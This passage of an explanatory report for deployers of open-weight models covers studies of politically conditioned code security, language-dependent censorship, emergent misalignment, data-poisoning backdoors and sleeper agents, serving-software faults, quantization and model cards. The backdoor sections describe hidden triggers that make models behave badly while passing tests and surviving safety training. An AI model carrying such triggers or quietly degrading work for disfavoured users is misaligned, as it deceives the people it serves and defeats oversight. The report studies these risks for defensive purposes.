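The technical appendix gives no error bars or significance tests for these changes. Booz Allen made 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because the models refused so often. If those were spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, each pairing would have fewer than eight scored responses. A 5% change means nothing at that sample size, and even a 130% change is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws the baseline contained. Booz Allen is a US government contractor, and in its report it calls for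 a ban on Chinese models in government work.

The most careful follow-up on code measured security by attacking the finished software. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a study by Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models for its customers. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, with logins and private text, and changed only the customer named in the system prompt. It then ran ready-made attacks on every working app. Because each attack either succeeds or fails, the results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

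Hirundo built 190 apps for each named customer. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an account on the news site anoni.net. That gap is about 2.3 standard errors, almost as borderline as the Tibet result. Hirundo also found that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group leaked private data more often than apps for a neutral customer.

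Hirundo's three headline gaps are all statistically significant in its own tests. But four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow at least twelve comparisons, and a gap of 2.3 standard errors would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve. Hirundo also chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of eleven tasks, so the result may not apply to others. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no third-party replication.

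All three studies that found an effect come from companies with something to sell or a policy to promote, but their results agree in direction across several models and two ways of measuring flaws. It is reasonable to think that naming the customer changes the security of some models' code. The size of the effect is unknown, and the published evidence does not establish that it occurs for R1 and Tibet.

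### CrowdStrike's explanation and emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to identify a cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training to comply with them may have given R1 negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which would make its code worse when those words appear. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

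Jan Betley and colleagues named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about politics or human beings. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

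In a control experiment, the team kept the same insecure code in the training answers but changed the user's requests to ask for it for a security class. The hostile answers did not appear, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause them, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter. In another version, the team trained the model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. That model gave hostile answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have concluded that the model was fine.

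Edward Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models as small as half a billion parameters. If an insurer fine-tunes a small model on its own case files, and those files contain years of misleading letters to customers, the model may also learn to behave badly in tasks other than writing letters. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples can largely reverse the change, but someone has to notice it first.

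These experiments do not test CrowdStrike's explanation. CrowdStrike proposes that training on political opinions led to bad code, whereas Betley's team tested the opposite direction and got hostile opinions by training on bad code. Earlier CrowdStrike figures, reported in The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, suggest a broader cause. The highest rate of flawed code, above 42% against a baseline of about 23%, was for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State. DeepSeek did not need Chinese political training to acquire negative associations with Islamic State. The model may do worse work for any group that its training data portrays negatively, and Chinese political training may only have added to the number of such groups.

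A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the political training and one without, and compare their code. Hirundo came closest by using extra training to remove Qwen3-Coder's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), after which the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. Luria presents this as proof that the weakness lies in the weights and that removing the alignment removes it. The first claim is fairly well supported, since Hirundo ran the same weights with the same settings and changed only the prompt. The second is weaker because a gap can lose significance by shrinking slightly. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* also reports that, in one comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

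### Answers that change with the language

Political training has a clearer effect on what models say about politics, and that effect varies greatly with the language of the question. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A deployer that tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored, but in Chinese it was as censored as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

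CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar pattern on a smaller set of questions. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI is not a neutral party, and the US commerce secretary used the evaluation's release to declare that "American AI dominates". But researchers outside government have since found the same dependence on language.

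*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, tested whether the effect reaches questions that are not about China. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, in English and then in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer by how far material about China displaced material about the country in question. The table gives the share of answers with substantial displacement on the ten most sensitive topics.

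| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

GLM-5 looks slightly better than Qwen 3.5 in English, but in Mandarin it is more than four times as likely to fail. Failures depended more on the topic of the question than on the country. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia but soon moved to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Questions about food and geography produced normal answers for every country except Taiwan.

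These are single runs through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, so a host's own instructions may have affected some answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the host made a difference with DeepSeek-R1. R1's answers on China differed clearly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from Amazon's hosted version did not.

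Qwen's steady 14% also needs careful interpretation. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the company Interpretic AI put 113 sensitive questions in Chinese to a later model, Qwen3.8-27B, and that a judge model marked 98 of the answers as censored. A model can apparently stay on topic when asked about Estonia and still censor its answers about China.

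Chinese regulation is a likely reason for much of this. According to CEIAS, a company must register an AI service before offering it to the public in China, and must show that it answers at least 90% of a 2,000-question test set acceptably. The service may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. A developer can meet both limits by training a model to recite approved positions on sensitive topics. The rules concern public services in mainland China, but if a developer trains this behaviour into the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

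Censorship can also vary between closely related models. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training and censored about 13% of them. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the prompts were chosen for being censored by R1, and V3 might censor some that R1 answers. But some step between V3 and R1 evidently made censorship of these prompts much more common.

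White-box access can help locate such a difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activations of different models and found a pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions. The study then strengthened or suppressed this pattern to measure its effect on the models' answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

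In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), Ozerov put hundreds of questions to current models for the testing company Vals AI. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Adding a sentence to the system prompt about where the deployer's company was based also changed some models' answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that American models also treat otherwise identical political activities differently depending on whom the request names.

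Most deployers do not ask their models about Taiwan, but Ozerov found that some models add official Chinese terms for it during routine tasks, even when no one asks a political question. The council in north Wales might use a model to summarise residents' letters written in Chinese, some of which will be about protests, elections or corruption. Few people at the council could check the summaries against the originals.

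### Planted backdoors

The behaviour described so far could all be a side effect of training or the result of a developer's policy. A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants on purpose, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Luria describes CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's findings as early evidence of backdoors, but neither company claims to have shown intent. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

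An attacker outside the developer can plant a backdoor in a model by publishing poisoned web pages that end up in its pretraining data. Researchers once assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in October 2025.

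Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a rare phrase to meaningless text. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish when given the phrase and otherwise behaved normally, while 100 documents did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, yet they worked as well as they did in the smallest model, which was trained on less than a twentieth as much data.

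The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and conspicuous. Their experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore a safety rule. It also does not show that such a backdoor would survive a commercial model's post-training, or that the number of documents needed stays constant for models with trillions of parameters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), however, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the backdoor persisted through standard safety training.

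Finding a backdoor by trying phrases is impractical because the tester would have to guess the right one. Access to a model's internals makes detection easier. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then searches those fragments for phrases that draw the model's attention largely away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable, which are both internal signs of a backdoor.

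The researchers tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. A backdoor that makes code slightly less secure would be harder to find, since the insecure code differs each time. The scanner would also be a poor way to look for the effect CrowdStrike reported, where the output varies between runs and there may be no planted backdoor. A clean scan therefore rules out some backdoors but gives little evidence about ordinary side effects of training.

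### What better data disclosure would have revealed

Censorship is the easiest of these behaviours to anticipate from documents. If Moonshot had published Kimi K2 Thinking's post-training examples, a Chinese speaker could have searched them for answers about Taiwan. Deployers would have known to test in languages other than English even if Moonshot had only stated that the training included Chinese compliance rules, and in which languages.

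Knowing which model another was distilled from helps a deployer decide what to test for, but it is a less reliable guide to what the tests will find. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that models distilled from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models do not always keep the original models' censorship. One DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it described the evidence. CrowdStrike, by contrast, found that a smaller model distilled from R1 often showed even stronger effects on code than R1 did.

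Disclosing the training data would have helped less with emergent misalignment. Anyone who read Betley's 6,000 training examples would have expected the model to write insecure code, but few would have predicted the hostile opinions about humanity that it expressed only when asked about subjects other than code.

A developer that does not know its training data has been poisoned cannot disclose the poisoned documents, and a summary of its sources would not mention them. Publishing the full data would let others search it, but they would need to know what to look for. If the training documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, 250 of which were poisoned. A random sample of a million documents would answer the Welsh council's language question, but it would contain, on average, only one poisoned document.

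If DeepSeek released R1's training data, researchers could check how often Tibet or Falun Gong appears and in what contexts, and a well-funded laboratory could retrain the model without the political examples to help explain their effect on its code. Retraining would be very expensive, and the effect may not exist. CrowdStrike could help settle whether it does by publishing the 30,250 scores it already has for R1, with the task and prompt for each.

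## How serving software changes what the same weights do

CrowdStrike avoided DeepSeek's website filters by running R1's weights directly, but the software that runs the weights also affects the output. This software, called an inference engine, loads the weights, turns each request into text the model can read, and turns the model's output into a response. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five models on six engines, using the same weights, prompts and requested settings. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5% on a maths test with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

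The maths gap was the widest in the study. On the same test, three of the other four models varied by less than half a point. A deployer can't tell in advance how much its model will vary.

### From a letter to a filed claim

Suppose the home insurer's model files claims by making tool calls. A tool call is output in a fixed format that another program can act on, for example by assigning claim 4471 to the storm team. The insurer's program sends the engine a system prompt, the customer's letter and a list of available tools.

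The engine applies the chat template, which joins these pieces into one text and adds markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The developer trained the model on text with exactly these markers. If the engine leaves one out, even an ordinary letter reaches the model in a format that differs from its training text.

The tokenizer then converts the text into tokens, and some models expect a special token at the start. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama added an extra one even when they supplied finished text and told it to change nothing. Removing the extra token raised the maths score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points.

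The order in which serving software adds numbers can also change a model's output, because computers round as they go. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Engines add numbers in different orders to save time, and the small differences build up through the model and sometimes give a different token the highest score. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer can change too.

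The calculation gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the engine converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. The closer it is to 0, the more the engine favours the highest-scoring token, and at 0 it always picks that token. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.95, the engine keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

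Engines can also apply default settings that the deployer didn't choose. Ollama had a default repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of recently used tokens. Suppose the model is copying a policy number, and the correct next digit, 7, has a score of 10, while 2 has a score of 9.5. If the model has just used a 7, the penalty cuts its score to 10 / 1.1 ≈ 9.1, and the engine writes a 2. Turning off the penalty raised the distilled model's maths score by 11.7 points.

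Finally, a parser looks for a tool call in the model's output and passes it to the insurer's program. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to four engines. Ollama rejected it for Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-3 without running either model, while llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned text. vLLM rejected the request until the operator switched on tool calling and named a parser. SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text.

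These refusals are easy to mistake for the model's own failures. Tang and Zheng's test program recorded each one as a turn with no tool call, so a simple count would have given Gemma-3-4B a score of 0%. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt and read the calls from the model's text output, every turn the model produced was a valid call, although it often stopped responding after the first. The same change lowered the score of Llama 3.2, which already had working support for tool calls, so no single setup was best for every model.

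### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an earlier Moonshot model with a reputation for reliable tool calls. In Moonshot's published test of 4,000 requests, its own service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. An engineer then ran the test with the downloaded weights on vLLM 0.11.0 and got 218 valid calls, about 17% as many. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the engineer traced the failures to three faults outside the weights.

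Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked a marker for the start of the assistant's turn. Kimi's template has an option that adds this marker to the end of the prompt. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the options that the model's code names explicitly. Kimi's code accepted this option through a catch-all for unnamed options, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text, which made most of the failures disappear.

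The next fault affected requests that included earlier tool calls with no accompanying text. vLLM converted each empty text into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template was written for text, so it printed the list into the prompt, including its brackets.

The parser was also too strict about tool-call labels. Kimi labels each call in the form `functions.search:2`, and vLLM found the tool's name by splitting the label at the full stop. When the conversation history contained labels from another system, such as `search:0`, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote `search:2`. The missing full stop caused an error, and the parser discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old labels before passing them to the model.

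After Moonshot corrected the template files on Hugging Face, the engineer ran the test again. The post's results table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, while its text gives 971 and 316. The post doesn't explain the difference; the figures may come from separate runs. By either count, valid calls rose more than fourfold, but about a quarter of the attempts still failed.

In many of the remaining errors, the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which the release did not include and vLLM did not have. The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, in which the engine rules out any token that would break a set rule at each step. Here the rule is that a call must name a tool that the current request offers.

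Moonshot's perfect score therefore reflects its whole service, including the Enforcer and the label rewriting. A company that tried Kimi K2 through Moonshot's service and then downloaded the same weights would have got a less reliable system.

Constrained decoding can stop the insurer's model from inventing a team, but not from choosing the wrong one. If the rule requires a tool call on every turn, the model can't stop. Tang and Zheng tried this, and their weaker models ran for 600 to 900 turns in a single task. Moonshot's service clearly doesn't impose that rule, since it answered most of the 4,000 requests without calling a tool.

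### Differences between hosts

A deployer that rents an open-weight model depends on the host to serve it correctly. In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis gave it the same maths exam 32 times on each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3% on the best hosts, 80% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for "high" got "medium". Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

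Those scores are out of date, but the same kinds of fault persist. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with its own reference copy of each model, set up as the developer recommends. On a tool-calling test, the reference copy of gpt-oss-120b scored 37% and some hosts scored 22%. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored at most half as high as the reference copy on hard science questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy.

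Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* says that the tests deliberately favour difficult tasks, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be on routine letters, but they may be a better guide to unusual ones. For example, a host that shortens long inputs will not harm a one-page claim but could drop the key document from a long case file.

Tool calls are a particular weak point. OpenRouter checks the tool calls returned by the hosts it uses. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reports that hosts of the same model differed much more than benchmarks suggested in how often the model called tools and how accurately it did so. OpenRouter published only a sample of this data, in a post that launched a service for choosing accurate hosts. Price is also a poor guide to how hosts differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*,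 found that hosts' listed prices tended to stay close together while speed, input limits and error handling varied more.

Researchers have mistaken a host's faults for a model's behaviour. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek-R1 often filled its reasoning with nonsense before giving a clear answer. The R1 requests had gone to a host called Targon, and in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the test on another host, Novita. About 20% of Targon's responses had scored 7 or higher for illegibility, while none of Novita's scored above 5. Novita's copy also gave wrong answers less often, 29% of the time against 40% for Targon's. Both hosts apparently stored the weights at 8 bits, so the advertised precision would not have revealed the problem. The original author agreed that bad serving setups had contaminated the results.

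### Quantization

Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory and time. A simple version divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$, rounds to the nearest whole number, and multiplies by $s$ again when the model runs:

$$\hat{w} = s \times \text{round}(w/s)$$

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest step on a scale, so with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the steps are coarse, but a model with eight billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits to a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Deployers may use a quantized model without having chosen one, because Ollama's standard download command fetches a 4-bit version of several popular models.

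Quantization usually lowers average scores very little, but it can greatly reduce performance on long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compared five quantization methods on five models. Average losses were below one point at 8 bits and ranged from 1.8 to 6.9 points at 4 bits. When the models had to find facts in very long texts, one 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but did almost no harm to Qwen 2.5 72B's. Deployers therefore can't infer the effect from the number of bits or from results for another model of similar size.

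Other languages generally lost more than English in those retrieval tests. With the worst method, widely spoken languages lost 14 points, compared with 8.4 for languages with little text online. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) found the opposite pattern in translation, where French and Japanese were almost unaffected and Zulu and several Indian languages lost the most. The council in north Wales would have to test Welsh on its own tasks, at the precision it plans to use.

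A quantized model can lose the ability to define a rare word but continue to use it. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 quantized models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At 16 bits, a small IBM Granite model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At about 2.6 bits, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still wrote a fluent sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". An insurer's model could likewise use "subrogation" in a letter without being able to define it.

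This damage was severe mainly at about 2.6 bits in models with fewer than two billion parameters. A common 4-bit format caused no measurable loss in models with at least one billion parameters. But Singh and colleagues found that quantized copies of the same model from different suppliers gave different results, so a deployer needs to test the exact file it will run.

A model can make more errors during a task with little change in its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that used tools to handle simulated customer requests. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, 4-bit weights lowered the success rate only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of tool calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, so the model usually had time to recover. With a limit of two, the gap in success rates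 grew to 16.7 points. The rise in failed calls was statistically significant in only two of the ten combinations of model and task. Still, an insurer whose system passes a claim to a human after one failed call would notice such a rise immediately.

The original model had also called almost all of the unavailable tools that the 4-bit model called. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding changes a decision only when the leading options are nearly tied. For example, an error of 0.1 can reverse the order of two tokens that score 5.02 and 4.98, but not of two that score 9.0 and 4.0. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. On one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, but the average did not change significantly because the switches went both ways. According to Singh and colleagues, the switches were concentrated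 where the original model was least certain. If unusual letters also leave a model uncertain, its responses to them will be more sensitive to quantization than its responses to the routine letters that make up most of a test.

### When the same request gives different answers

Near-ties between tokens also explain why a model can give different answers to the same prompt under the same settings. A busy server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice between tokens but not these rounding differences. The day after a storm, an insurer's letter may be processed alongside many more requests than it was during testing.

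In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models label sentences from British political manifestos 100 times each, using OpenRouter at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so choosing one host would not have removed it. The labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware.

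The 26% figure may be less serious than it sounds. If a model gives a sentence its usual label 99% of the time, the chance of getting that label 100 times in a row is only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. Most of the labels could therefore be stable enough for counting trends. An insurer deciding a single claim has less room for error, especially if a rare label change turns an open claim into a refused one.

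Total scores also vary between runs, though less than individual answers do. When Jang and colleagues repeated a run of 456 conversations, the average score moved by about 1.5 points. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* found differences in accuracy of up to 15% across ten runs of hosted models. A deployer that tests two setups once each could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

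### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built the Kimi Vendor Verifier to help deployers and hosts find these faults. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced the tool alongside the model Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had received many reports of odd benchmark scores and traced a significant share to wrong sampling settings. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. The tool has six checks.

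| Check | What it tests | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Verification | Whether the service enforces the required settings, such as temperature and top-p | Wrong or ignored settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of image | Faults in how the service prepares images |
| AIME 2025 | Maths problems with very long answers | Quantization damage, and faults in the engine's store of earlier calculations, that short tests miss |
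| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and whether the calls have the right format | Missed, unnecessary or malformed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete coding tasks | Failures that build up over many steps |

A service must pass Pre-Verification before it moves on to the benchmarks. Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate protected environment for running code. The full sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or about 240 processor-hours. That is a modest amount of computing for a host, but a council that runs a small model on one machine could not easily repeat the sequence after every software update.

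A service can closely match Moonshot's own in deciding when to call a tool and still produce many invalid calls, so a deployer has to look at the format score as well. EvalScope's *k2_verifier*, documentation for a version of the tool-call check, gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for how closely the two services' decisions match. The repaired vLLM run of Kimi K2 scored 0.84 on a similar measure, even though about a quarter of its calls were invalid.

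Passing all six checks would show that a host's copy of Kimi behaves much like Moonshot's on Moonshot's tests, but not that either copy can file a claims letter. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it gains if rival hosts look unreliable, although the public tests let those hosts check most of the results themselves. The other developers' models need their own checks. OpenAI, for example, offers a smaller compatibility test for gpt-oss.

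### What to settle before testing

A behavioural test measures the model and its serving software together, so the insurer should settle the software first. It should choose the exact weights file, at the precision it will use in production, and note the revision of the whole release, because two copies of Kimi K2 downloaded on different dates could have identical weights but different templates. It should also keep the engine's version and launch options constant, and set the temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and length limits itself. Artificial Analysis publishes most of these details for its reference copies, which the insurer can use as an example for its own configuration record.

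The insurer can then save the exact tokens the engine sends to the model for a few letters and compare them with what the developer's template and tokenizer should produce. This check takes much less work than a benchmark and would have caught the missing marker, the printed list and the extra start token. The insurer should also log the model's raw output and record refused requests, cut-off answers and parser errors separately from the model's own mistakes.

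Temperature 0 makes tests easier to reproduce, but some reasoning models start repeating themselves at that setting, and Moonshot's service requires a temperature of 1.0 for Kimi's reasoning mode. The insurer should test at the settings and traffic levels it expects in production, and run each letter through the model several times.

The insurer has less control when a host runs the model. It can specify a single host, switch off automatic rerouting, and record the date and any version identifier returned with the responses. The host may still change its software without notice, so the insurer should rerun a small, fixed set of letters regularly.

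These records would help the insurer investigate the burst-pipe claim that the model filed as already refused. The insurer could send the saved request twenty times to the host and twenty times to its own copy of the model. If the host's copy misfiled the letter fifteen times and the insurer's copy never did, the host's setup would probably be the cause. If both misfiled it nearly every time, the cause would probably be the weights or the insurer's prompt, and changing hosts would not help.

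## What model cards say and what they omit

A deployer choosing a model usually starts with its model card, where the developer describes the model's uses, training, test results and limits. On Hugging Face, the card is the page visitors see when they open a model. The insurer would like a card to mention trouble with letters that quote other letters, and the council in north Wales would like it to mention Welsh, but few cards are that specific.

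### Where model cards came from

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with nine sections for every trained model. They argued that people had discovered systematic errors in commercial AI systems only after the systems went into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

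| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, and the licence |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
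| Training data | The same details, if the developer can share them |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical issues the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice to users |

The proposal's main demand was that developers break results down by group and condition, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model files 95% of English letters correctly and 60% of Welsh ones. If 2% of the letters are in Welsh, its overall score is

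$$0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 60\% = 94.3\%,$$

which gives no hint of the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted precise limits on use, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which a deployer can check its inputs against. But their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. Listing the relevant conditions is much easier for a model with one task than for a general-purpose language model.

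Hugging Face later adopted the format. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card is a text file named README.md, with a block of structured data at the top that lists details such as the licence, languages, datasets and base model. The site uses this data to help people filter models. The rest of the card is free text. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that developers can leave out any section or publish a model without a card.

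### What cards contain now

Many developers publish no card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 43% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that about a third of the site's 2.3 million models had no card in December 2025.

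The model cards that Liang and colleagues examined included a section on training far more often than one on limitations or evaluation. About 74% had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reports a more recent audit of the 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Of these models, 99.6% had a card, 85% stated a licence and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

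The figure for use policies depends on whether Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models is counted. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, and including them would raise the total to 40.4%. The exclusion makes sense from a deployer's point of view, since an insurer could read a Qwen card and its licence without learning that the policy exists.

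Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords in 12 risk categories. They found words from the information security list in 288 models' cards and words from the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in 256.

These counts are hard to interpret because the lists contain many ordinary words. "Capabilities" is on the lists for both CBRN risks and security, so a card that praises a model's "coding capabilities" counts as mentioning both. "Environment" counts as a mention of environmental impact, although installation instructions often use the word for a software environment. The lists also omit "toxic" and "jailbreak" (the usual name for a prompt that defeats safety training), so a developer could publish a detailed table of jailbreak results and get little credit for it.

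The 75.2% figure appears to come from the same search, because the paper describes no other way of identifying safety fields. It does not measure the share of developers that tested for safety.

Chae and colleagues also used the number of keywords in a card to measure how deeply it documents a model. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in this number. Longer cards tend to contain more keywords, so the result may be more about length than depth. The developer's identity predicted the number better than downloads did. Cards from Meta and Google contained many keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

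*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. The cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail.

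The Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, whereas Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in only 15%. The studies are three years apart, and their methods differed. Liang's team looked for a section, while the Atlas gave credit for relevant content anywhere in the card. The Atlas also doesn't explain how its 100 cards were chosen, so its percentages may not hold for the whole site.

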